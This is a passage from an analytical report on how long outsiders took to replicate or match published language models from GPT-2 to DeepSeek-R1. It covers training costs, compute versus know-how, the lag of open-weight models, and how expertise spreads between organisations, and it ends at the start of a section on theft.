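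The hardest thing to write down may be which experiments to run. Hugging Face warns that "knowing how to run experiments isn't enough", and advises teams to ask whether a change will help their particular use or improve training, but those questions rule out very little. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* is a public index that includes null results, so a newcomer can avoid repeating them. One entry concludes that the best learning-rate schedule is a cosine curve, which requires the team to decide in advance when training will end. Marin used a different schedule for its 8-billion-parameter model, partly so that it could keep training for as long as it liked. A reader who copied the winning schedule would have missed this practical reason for choosing another.

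### Is publication catching up?

There is a strong case that know-how becomes public within a few years for models like those of 2022. One engineer with part-time help can now keep a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model going. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher, following a public recipe based mainly on SmolLM3, reproduced the main stages of post-training on a single machine within weeks. This is the company's own account of a small-scale project.

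Public advice did not save a skilled team at Argonne from an early failure in 2026, when it tried to train a model with 80 billion parameters, less than half the size of OPT. Foreman's group had good public software, a supercomputer and years of published advice. It chose learning rates with short tests and tried three optimizers, but all three runs broke down within 14 steps, and one used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman blames bf16 at a width of 9,216 rather than poor tuning. That cannot be the whole explanation, because BLOOM trained in bf16 at a width of 14,336. The remedies he gives, a slower initial increase in the learning rate and gradient clipping, were already standard in 2022.

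New problems also keep arising at the frontier. Neither OPT nor BLOOM had a router, so DeepSeek could not have learned about unstable routing from their logs. DeepSeek published its remedies along with the model, which suggests that the delay between solving a problem and publishing the solution can be very short when a developer wants to share. Outsiders cannot measure the delay for developers that do not want to share, because there is no public record of when they solved a problem. An outsider can now build a 2022-style model from a public recipe, but would still have to work out much of the data and reinforcement learning alone to match the best current models.

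## How long did outsiders take to replicate published language models?

Outsiders took between three months and two years to match the best-known language models of 2019 to 2025. The time for any one model depends on what counts as a match. A replication is a deliberate attempt to rebuild a published model and match its reported performance. An emulation reaches similar or better performance without trying to copy the original closely. An open equivalent is a model of about the same ability whose weights people outside the developer can obtain.

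The numbers in brackets are calendar months since the original's announcement. A dash marks a case with no well-established date.

| Original | What the developer disclosed | First emulation | First declared replication | First open equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper and a small version | Grover, May 2019 (3) | Leahy, June 2019 (4), much weaker; OpenGPT-2, August 2019 (6) | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 (6) |
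| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper with many settings | Gopher, December 2020 (7) | OPT-175B, May 2022 (24), disputed | OPT-175B, May 2022 (24), on request, disputed |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | Paper | LLaMA, February 2023 (11) | – | LLaMA, February 2023 (11), on request |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Results, almost nothing on method | – | – | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (16) |
| o1, September 2024 | Results and the general idea | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4) | – | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4) |
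| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Paper and weights | – | Small-scale copies of the method within weeks | R1 itself (0) |

### Two student copies of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because it feared malicious uses, and was releasing a much smaller one instead. OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August.

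In May 2019, before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model in the same style. Like OpenAI, they withheld their large versions, which they used to study how to detect machine-written text.

In June, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a full-size copy of GPT-2. He had never worked with a transformer before the project, which he estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* took about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google lent him the chips for free, and the training run lasted about a week.

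Leahy listed the places where he had to guess. The GPT-2 paper did not explain how OpenAI joined separate texts for training. He was unsure about the learning rate schedule and about dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The usual optimizer, Adam, needed more memory than his chips had, so he used another. He also made a change of his own by favouring long texts.

He planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. OpenAI then helped him test it, and he published the results in *Addendum*. *Addendum* reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

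| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy now doubted that his model wrote as well as the smallest GPT-2, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. He had assumed it was equal because he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could. His tests had not shown the gap because he had let training text get into the test data. He blamed the gap on his training setup and hyperparameters, and thought he had found faults that would be easy to fix. But he decided to stop work and not release the model, so nobody found out whether he was right.

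Two master's students at Brown University came much closer in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had any experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code instead of writing their training program from the paper, and kept its hyperparameters almost unchanged. Training from scratch would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again provided the computing.

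The students rebuilt the dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They could not tell whether their filtering matched OpenAI's, because OpenAI had never published its criteria and the GPT-2 researchers did not answer their questions. Their model had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they released the weights and the data. Raff, by contrast, reproduced almost none of the papers whose authors did not answer questions.

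Both projects began with the same paper and free chips from Google. The most obvious difference is that the Brown students also had a program that had already trained a similar model, and its settings. They may also have been more careful, so one success and one failure are not enough to tell how much the program helped.

Other replications were never made public. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It did not name them or say how good their models were. If some of them finished before the summer, the true replication time was shorter than the table shows. That month NVIDIA trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's.

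The cost of matching GPT-2 has since fallen. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced code that trains a model of GPT-2's quality in three hours for about $73. OpenAI's 2019 training run cost about $43,000.

### Seven months or two years for GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and later sold access to the model, but did not release the weights. Much of what is known about the models that followed comes from Cottier, a researcher who built a database of them in 2022. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, or more.

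| Model | Developer | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | finished December 2020 | 7 |
| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | announced May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | finished about June 2021 | about 12 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | announced October 2021 | 17 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | announced December 2021 | 19 |
| PaLM | Google | published April 2022 | 23 |
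| OPT-175B | Meta | published May 2022 | 24 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | announced August 2022 | 27 |

A large number of parameters did not by itself put a model on this list. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from about the same time as Gopher, had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. The usual approximation for training compute gives

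PanGu-alpha: 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

so PanGu-alpha had about a sixth of GPT-3's training. Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly the weaker model. HyperClova was harder to judge. Its developer had published little beyond a press release, and estimates of its training compute differed by a factor of ten. Cottier gave it even odds of being at least as capable as GPT-3.

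Gopher's seven months run to the end of training. DeepMind did not describe the model publicly until December 2021, a year later, so an observer relying on announcements would have thought DeepMind took 19 months. DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told Cottier that work on larger language models had begun soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The seven months therefore do not show how long a laboratory starting from the GPT-3 paper would have needed.

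Only two projects clearly set out to copy GPT-3. One was EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy co-founded to replicate GPT-3 after his GPT-2 experiment. In January 2022 it finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, used roughly 30% of GPT-3's compute, and performed worse than GPT-3. The other was Meta's OPT-175B. Cottier put the time from the start of the OPT project to the finished model at 78 days, compared with 92 for GPT-3. Meta's engineers finished training in early January 2022 and published in May. Most of the 24 months between the two papers had passed before the project began, since the engineers spent less than three months building the model and about four more preparing to release it.

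Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or government laboratory had replicated GPT-3 by itself in this period. BLOOM had public money and many academic contributors, but Hugging Face, a company, started the project and led its development.

### Did OPT-175B succeed?

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 standard tests of reading, everyday reasoning and school science. For most of them they used the scores in OpenAI's paper. When the prompt contained only the question, with no worked examples, the results were:

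| Result | Number of tests | Which |
|---|---|---|
| About equal | 10 | |
| OPT worse | 2 | ARC Challenge, MultiRC |
| OPT better | 1 | WiC |
| Too erratic to compare | 3 | CB, BoolQ, WSC |

(The paper gives the number of tests on which OPT did worse as three, but lists only these two. The remaining test is evidently WiC, on which OPT did better at every size.)

Several of these comparisons are weak. The CB test has only 56 questions, so a single answer changes the score by nearly two percentage points. On MultiRC, the team ran OpenAI's model through its paid service and could not reproduce the score in the GPT-3 paper, which suggests the two teams tested their models differently. The team also doubted OpenAI's figures for WiC, whose questions have only two possible answers. It left MultiRC and WiC out of its averages.

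OPT's average scores were close to GPT-3's when the prompt contained no worked examples. With one or more examples, the paper's text calls the two models similar, but the chart's caption says that OPT lags behind. This matters because learning from a few examples was the main ability that OpenAI had claimed for GPT-3. The paper also reports that OPT tended to repeat itself and that, when given an instruction, it often wrote a dialogue beginning with that instruction instead of carrying it out.

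Cottier's original report counted OPT as a successful replication, largely because of these scores. One reader objected that people who used both OPT and GPT-3 often complained that OPT was much worse in practice, perhaps even worse than the far smaller GPT-NeoX. Another had the same impression from conversations and online discussion. The first reader suspected that OPT's benchmark scores overstated its quality, but also noted in its defence that the GPT-3 people were using in 2022 was very different from the one OpenAI had described in 2020. By then OpenAI had fine-tuned versions of it to follow instructions.

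Cottier replied that Meta had compared OPT mainly with the 2020 results, so he did not think shifting standards explained much. His reply doesn't quite settle the question, because the complaints came from users, who may well have been comparing OPT with the newer versions. But he accepted the criticism, and wrote that if he were starting again he would probably not class OPT as a successful replication.

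His change of mind means that no declared attempt to replicate GPT-3 had succeeded by September 2022, when his survey ended. The replication time therefore rises from 24 months to more than 27, but the time until another laboratory first had a model as good as GPT-3 is still seven months.

The date of the first open equivalent is just as uncertain. Meta let anyone download the OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters, but gave the largest only to researchers who applied. GLM-130B also required an application. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 on three benchmarks by one to nine percentage points, but developers tend to choose benchmarks that suit their model. In mid-November 2022, nearly 30 months after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet simply download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

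### From Chinchilla to DeepSeek-R1

DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper in March 2022 but did not release the weights. Its main finding was that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Eleven months later, Meta published LLaMA, for which it had applied this finding and trained small models on even more text than DeepMind had recommended. The largest LLaMA model performed about as well as Chinchilla. LLaMA was an emulation, since Meta wanted good small models and had no particular interest in copying Chinchilla.

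DeepMind's paper also reduced the compute needed to match older models. Cottier used its formula to calculate that a model with 15 billion parameters could equal GPT-3 with about a third of the original compute. Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the version of the formula he used was badly fitted, so his figures for model size and training text are doubtful, but the general conclusion that GPT-3 was inefficient still holds.

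When an open model first matched GPT-4 depends on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 121.8 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
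| Llama 2 70B (open) | July 2023 | 113.1 | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Mixtral 8x22B (open) | April 2024 | 121.2 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Llama 2 70B the first open model to approach the frontier, but it scored 13 points below the original GPT-4 on Epoch's scale. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, almost equalled the June version of GPT-4 after 13 months, though its score is uncertain by several points either way.

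Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a safer choice. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between its release and that of the first closed model to reach its score on another composite index. The gap for Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days. No closed model had scored as high until the spring of 2024, so Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months after the original GPT-4, must have scored higher than it.

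None of these open models was a copy. DeepSeek-V3 comfortably outscored GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the estimated compute, so DeepSeek's engineers must have trained it quite differently, without needing to know how OpenAI had made GPT-4.

The last two intervals are much shorter. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, with its weights, in January 2025, and Raschka puts the gap at 130 days. Within weeks, several groups had reproduced R1's training method on much smaller models, which were far less capable than R1.

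### Does withholding the method slow others down?

OpenAI described in some detail how it trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, and DeepMind did the same for Chinchilla. Open equivalents of these models took 6, 24 and 11 months to appear, an average of about 14. OpenAI withheld its methods for GPT-4 and o1, and open equivalents took 16 and 4 months, an average of 10. DeepSeek released R1's weights along with its method, so there was no wait for an open equivalent.

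Six models are too few to give much evidence about whether secrecy slowed other developers down, although these figures, taken at face value, would mean that it had no effect or even sped them up. The most extreme result possible was for the two secret models to have the two longest delays. There are 15 ways to choose two models out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 15, or about 7% of the time, even if secrecy made no difference. Researchers would usually not call that statistically significant.

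The models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with publication:

- Both of the models with withheld methods are recent. By 2023 many more companies had chips, experienced staff and public training software than in 2020, and this would have shortened the wait whatever OpenAI published. It could easily hide a delay that secrecy caused.
- GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Few outsiders could have afforded to match it quickly even with full instructions.
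- Developers have most reason to withhold the methods that rivals most want. Those are also the results that rivals will try hardest to match, so a valuable secret may have a short life for reasons unrelated to how well the company keeps it.

Some cases also fall between published and withheld. The GPT-2 paper omitted OpenAI's data filtering, and the GPT-3 paper came without code. OpenAI's announcement of o1, on the other hand, revealed that training a model to reason at length worked, which may have been the most useful thing for a rival to know. The choice of cases is biased too, because the table includes only famous models that somebody eventually matched. It leaves out any methods that outsiders never reproduced or never heard of.

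Looking at single omissions may be more informative. The Brown students did not know how OpenAI had filtered its training data, so they guessed, and they still got similar perplexities. Withholding that detail therefore gained OpenAI little time. This is only one detail of one small model, but the comparison holds the model, the year and the hardware constant.

### How far behind are open models now?

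Researchers now usually measure the lag between closed and open models on a continuous scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

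This test favors open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the best estimate of the open model's score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

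Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. The first is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. *How far behind are open models?* compares 8 private benchmarks with 9 public ones and finds a lag of 8–10 months on the private ones and 4–6 on the public ones. The second reason is that the leading companies have models they do not release. The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar index to cybersecurity, where the best open model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

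Raschka has a more recent figure for general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

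These figures are all capability lags, which measure the time until somebody releases a model that scores as well, by whatever method. A replication time measures how long it takes to rebuild a particular result, and it can be longer or shorter. DeepSeek-V3 closed the gap to GPT-4, although nobody outside OpenAI is known to have replicated GPT-4. Conversely, DeepMind matched GPT-3 with Gopher within seven months but did not release the weights, so the lag was no shorter for people who depended on open models.

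A capability lag also reflects the work of the fastest open developers, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have trained many large models. The lag of three or four months matters to a group that only wants to use a model, since it can download one from these developers. But we can infer very little from it about how long a new team would need to build such a model from the published papers.

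## What held the replicators back?

The groups that might have matched GPT-3 may have been delayed because they lacked the money for compute, the know-how, the training data or the interest. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, examines all four and ranks compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the second, with data mattering little. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the engineers and the data, and Cottier thought they were slow because they had not yet seen how useful such a model would be.

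### What GPT-3 and its copy cost

The ranges in brackets are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including tests and failed runs | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The totals are less certain than the figures for the final runs because Cottier got them by assuming that a project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run. He based that assumption on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. He also came to doubt that OPT was as good as GPT-3, so $6 million may be the price of a somewhat worse model.

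Most of the saving came from newer chips. Meta's A100s could do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as OpenAI's V100s, and cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported higher utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training program actually achieves: 47%, against 21% for GPT-3. Together these give

2.5 × (47 / 21) ≈ 5.6

which is most of the sevenfold difference, although Cottier warned that developers may measure utilisation in different ways. A team could have saved a good part of the money just by waiting for the A100, without learning anything new about training.

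People and data cost much less than compute. Cottier estimated that an average project of this kind spent $1.7 million on salaries and 16 times as much (range 3 to 81) on compute in total. He also estimated that the raw text for GPT-3 cost about $660,000 to collect. Both comparisons probably understate how scarce know-how was, because the salary figure leaves out the cost of finding engineers who can do the work, and the data figure leaves out filtering and mixing, which developers still document poorly.

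A researcher who trained large models told Cottier that universities mainly lacked engineers to write the software for training across many chips. That work is far from what doctoral students normally learn, and academia gives them little reward for it. But public software had already removed some of this obstacle. One of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 said that with NVIDIA's Megatron code and enough money, a high school student could do it.

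Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which obstacle stopped a project. Cottier did not know why the developers of PanGu-alpha had trained it on so little text. He thought they were about equally likely to have run out of time, run out of money or hit a technical fault they could not fix.

### How far money can replace skill

Cottier also worked out how much an inexperienced team could make up for by spending more. His formula for the total compute budget, B, is

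B = K × Q × C × D / U

- Q is the compute in the final run.
- C is the full rental price of a unit of compute.
- D is the fraction of that price the team actually pays. Cottier used 0.3 for a team that owns its chips.
- U is utilisation.
- K is the project's total compute divided by the compute in its final run. A team that makes more mistakes has a higher K.

GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and an A100 in 2022 cost about $0.0026 for every 10¹⁵ operations at its maximum speed, so

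Q × C = 3.14 × 10⁸ × $0.0026 ≈ $0.82 million

This is the price of a single perfect run at full rental price. The other three quantities show how far a real team is from that, and the formula can be rearranged to put them on one side:

U / (K × D) = $0.82 million / B

A team with $1 million therefore needs U / (K × D) to be at least 0.82, and a team with $10 million needs it to be at least 0.082. Cottier gave an example of a team near each level and one in between. The last column follows from his numbers.

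| Team | U | K | D | U / (K × D) | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four experienced engineers | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.095 | $8.6 million |

About ten times the money replaces most of the skill, but not all of it, because even the bottom team has trained models with billions of parameters before. The top team needs about a ninth of the bottom team's budget, though not all of that difference comes from skill. Better utilisation accounts for a factor of 1.7 and fewer tests and failures for a factor of 2.5, which together make about 4. The remaining factor of 2 comes from owning chips instead of renting them.

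Cottier was 70% confident that the model was broadly right, but he chose values of U, K and D that seemed reasonable rather than measuring them. His headline figures are therefore rough, at $2 million (0.5–5) for a leading laboratory and $10 million (3–30) for the small team. EleutherAI, the one small team with published figures, does not fit the model well. It spent only a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preparation, which makes its K 1.5, lower than Cottier assumed for the best laboratories. Stella Biderman, one of its leaders, explained that the group had already trained several smaller models and had "probably got a bit lucky".

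The formula also assumes that a team that fails can spend more money and try again. This works only if the team can tell that it has failed. Leahy believed his copy of GPT-2 was as good as the original until OpenAI helped him test it, and he would not have discovered his mistake just by having a larger budget.

Newer figures suggest that K can be much higher at the frontier. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on all research compute with what they spent on the final runs of released models. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public.

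| Company | Research compute over one year | Share spent on final runs | Implied K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

These values are too high for a team that only wants to copy one model, because they include basic research and models that the companies never released. For SmolLM3, whose developers relied heavily on published designs, the tests and debugging that Hugging Face reported bring K to only about 1.6.

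A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for them. MiniMax's low K fits this idea, but Z.ai's K does not. MiniMax's K also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and the company's share fell to about 12% when Denain and Wu left those models out of the final runs.

The high values of K also make it hard to separate compute from know-how. A laboratory that runs a hundred experiments to choose its settings uses compute to gain know-how. A rival who already knew the results could skip most of those experiments. Some of what Cottier counted as a shortage of compute was therefore a shortage of knowledge that more compute would have supplied.

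### Laboratories that were not trying

Google published PaLM, its first model clearly better than GPT-3, almost two years after GPT-3, but the delay was not due to a lack of money or skill. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that laboratories like it "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that she did not know whether building such a model would have been a priority. DeepMind, which was already scaling up its own models when the GPT-3 paper appeared, was much quicker. Cottier concluded that OpenAI had been paying the most attention to the benefits of scale, DeepMind less, and Google the least.

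He estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months (5 to 17) earlier than researchers would have expected, mostly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on one model than others were. He guessed that it brought forward the work at both DeepMind and Google by six months (1 to 18). He based that guess partly on comments from three researchers, and he could not tell whether the laboratories had reacted to the paper, to inside information or to the excitement that followed.

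Most of the excitement about GPT-3 came after the paper, when OpenAI let people use the model and they began posting the results on Twitter. Rethink Priorities lists publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and public training software. If that is right, a company that withholds its methods but demonstrates its model publicly still gives rivals much of what they need.

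EleutherAI formed in order to copy GPT-3, so lack of interest cannot explain its failure to match it. CoreWeave, a cloud company, gave the group free computing but had a limited budget, and chips were scarce. GPT-NeoX-20B used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 30% of GPT-3's compute. (Cottier's text mistakenly says roughly three times.) Sid Black, who did most of the work, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had enough skill for the full model and lacked only the compute. Cottier suspected this was too optimistic, because the team had never faced the problems that appear at full size.

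A participant in EleutherAI gave another reason, that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters partly because it did not want to speed up the field. Both reasons could be true, and one person's account is not enough to establish what the group would have done with unlimited chips. But if some capable groups hold back on purpose, replication times overstate the difficulty of the task.

### A forecast that was probably too low

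Cottier's forecast of how many more developers would build a GPT-3-like model shows how much he thought know-how mattered. By August 2022, about ten developers had built such a model, with at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The method in the Chinchilla paper had cut the cost to about a third, and he guessed that this would bring such a model within reach of about ten times as many developers, or 100 more by August 2024. He then intuitively reduced the number to 20 to allow for the shortage of skilled people.

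Epoch AI counts the models above the same compute threshold, not their developers. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 in April 2024. Two later Epoch AI reports give higher figures: *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) had 127 by October 2024, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives at least 324 that were probably above the threshold by May 2025. Some of the increase comes from better searching. A later recount by Epoch AI found about 170 American and 81 Chinese models by the end of August 2024, compared with about 12 and 4 two years earlier.

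That is about 235 new models from two countries. If Cottier's forecast had been right, about 30 developers worldwide would have had to produce an average of nearly eight of these models each. A few were that productive, and Meta had released a dozen by April 2024. But such a high average is hard to believe, so the forecast was probably too low. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI also counts image and video models, and models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

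Cottier may have overestimated the shortage of skilled people. He also could not have allowed for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, when he had nearly finished. Companies then became willing to spend far more than he expected. He had thought it plausible that even the biggest developers would not pay $100 million for the compute in one final training run by 2030. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs behind its released models. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times Cottier's threshold.

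He was right about what kind of organisation would build them. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues found, companies developed 71 by themselves, universities developed two, and government institutions developed two. Most of the rest were collaborations between companies and universities.

### Is compute or know-how the limit now?

The largest recent study favours compute, at least for the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the formula

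ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where s is the model's score. The period effect captures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect captures how much better one company's models do than others trained with the same compute at the same time, which the paper calls the company's "secret sauce".

Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's score in the first period and 88% in the last. Developers mattered more for small models. Microsoft's developer effect was worth about 60 times as much compute as a typical small developer's, while DeepSeek's was worth only 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for compute and date, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

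Mertens and colleagues argue that these advantages are small beside the growth in compute, which rose about 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and that of the last. But the formula uses the logarithm of compute, and on that scale a factor of 60 is worth nearly half as much as a factor of 5,000:

log 60 / log 5,000 ≈ 1.8 / 3.7 ≈ 0.48

The best developer's advantage was sizable, but it may not come from know-how alone, because the developer effect also includes better data and the use of stronger models as teachers. The study's more important limit for replication is that it includes only finished models, so it leaves out teams that had the chips but couldn't keep their training runs stable.

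Chinese companies provide a different test, because American export controls restrict their access to chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It considers three ways for such companies to compensate:

- They could invent better methods. But testing a method takes compute, and the richer laboratories also pay more for researchers.
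- They could copy methods from the leaders. But the leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their weights.
- They could train on the outputs of the leaders' models, often called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this could reduce the compute needed several times over, though probably not tenfold.

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It thinks the gap in ability between American and Chinese companies has stayed about the same because the gap in compute has. But know-how leaking from the leaders at a steady rate could also keep the gap in ability steady, so this observation cannot separate the two causes. The companies' budgets are consistent with a shortage of chips. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on compute than on salaries and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute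 makes up more than 50%*.

A shortage of chips probably held these companies back more than a lack of know-how. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did on research compute, yet it has released some of the best open models, which would be very difficult without basic know-how. Distillation may account for part of the models' ability, but Z.ai still had to train them itself.

A team can have the hardware for large training runs but lack the experience to manage them. Foreman's group at Argonne had a supercomputer but could not keep its large runs stable.

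## How does know-how move between organisations?

A company that has chips but lacks experience can hire people who have done the work, ask its suppliers for help or steal documents. It can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which passes on an ability without the know-how behind it.

### People who change employer

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for the private techniques companies use to design and train models. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. According to the testimony, such a secret often takes only a few sentences to state, perhaps one, and researchers who change jobs frequently carry these secrets in their heads to other companies and countries.

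An employer can forbid departing staff to repeat a secret that fits in one sentence, the kind Collins called concealed knowledge. But staff also take their judgement with them, such as a sense of when to leave an unstable training run alone, and no contract can make them forget it.

Anthropic's early history suggests how much know-how a group can take with it to a new organisation. Several of the people who founded the company in 2021 had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. By December of that year, Anthropic had published experiments on a model with 52 billion parameters. BigScience, whose engineers had no such background, was then still struggling with its trial run. The comparison is rough, because BigScience's model was twice the size and the two groups had different resources. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Gopher, had also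 come from OpenAI.

Pay is another kind of evidence. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was describing a competitor, so the figure may be inflated. If it is right, one bonus would have been about twice Cottier's estimate of the cost of all the compute behind GPT-3. Such a bonus could still be worth paying for know-how alone. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and at a company with a similar budget, a new hire who made 2% of the experiments unnecessary would save $100 million.

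But companies may be paying for something other than know-how. A very able researcher is valuable for solving new problems, regardless of what they remember from earlier work. A company may also hire someone to deprive a rival of them, and would then gain even if the new employee passed on nothing.

These explanations predict different patterns of pay. Much training know-how becomes public within a few years, so a company buying know-how should pay most for people who have just left a leading laboratory and much less for those who left two years ago. A company buying talent should care less about when someone left. Testing this would require pay records that companies keep private, so the size of the offers is weak evidence of how much know-how is moving between companies.

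### Help from suppliers

According to Hugging Face, the people and companies who shared their expertise were the most important part of the technology behind BLOOM. Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers spent many weeks working on what the project needed. They and NVIDIA's engineers also gave "experiential advice", including the warning against fp16. The PyTorch team fixed several bugs. Hugging Face names six outsiders as the engineering foundation of the project over 14 months.

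This resembles the laboratory visits that spread the TEA laser, except that the laser builders were asking rivals, some of whom answered only what they had to. A chipmaker wants its customers' training runs to succeed so that they buy more chips. It can also pass lessons from one customer to another, even if neither publishes anything.

An acknowledgement cannot show how long BLOOM would have taken without this help. Not every team can count on such help, either. BLOOM was a public project on a French national supercomputer, which made it easy to support. A group under sanctions, or one that wanted to hide what it was building, would have to rely on the suppliers' public software and manuals.

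### Theft

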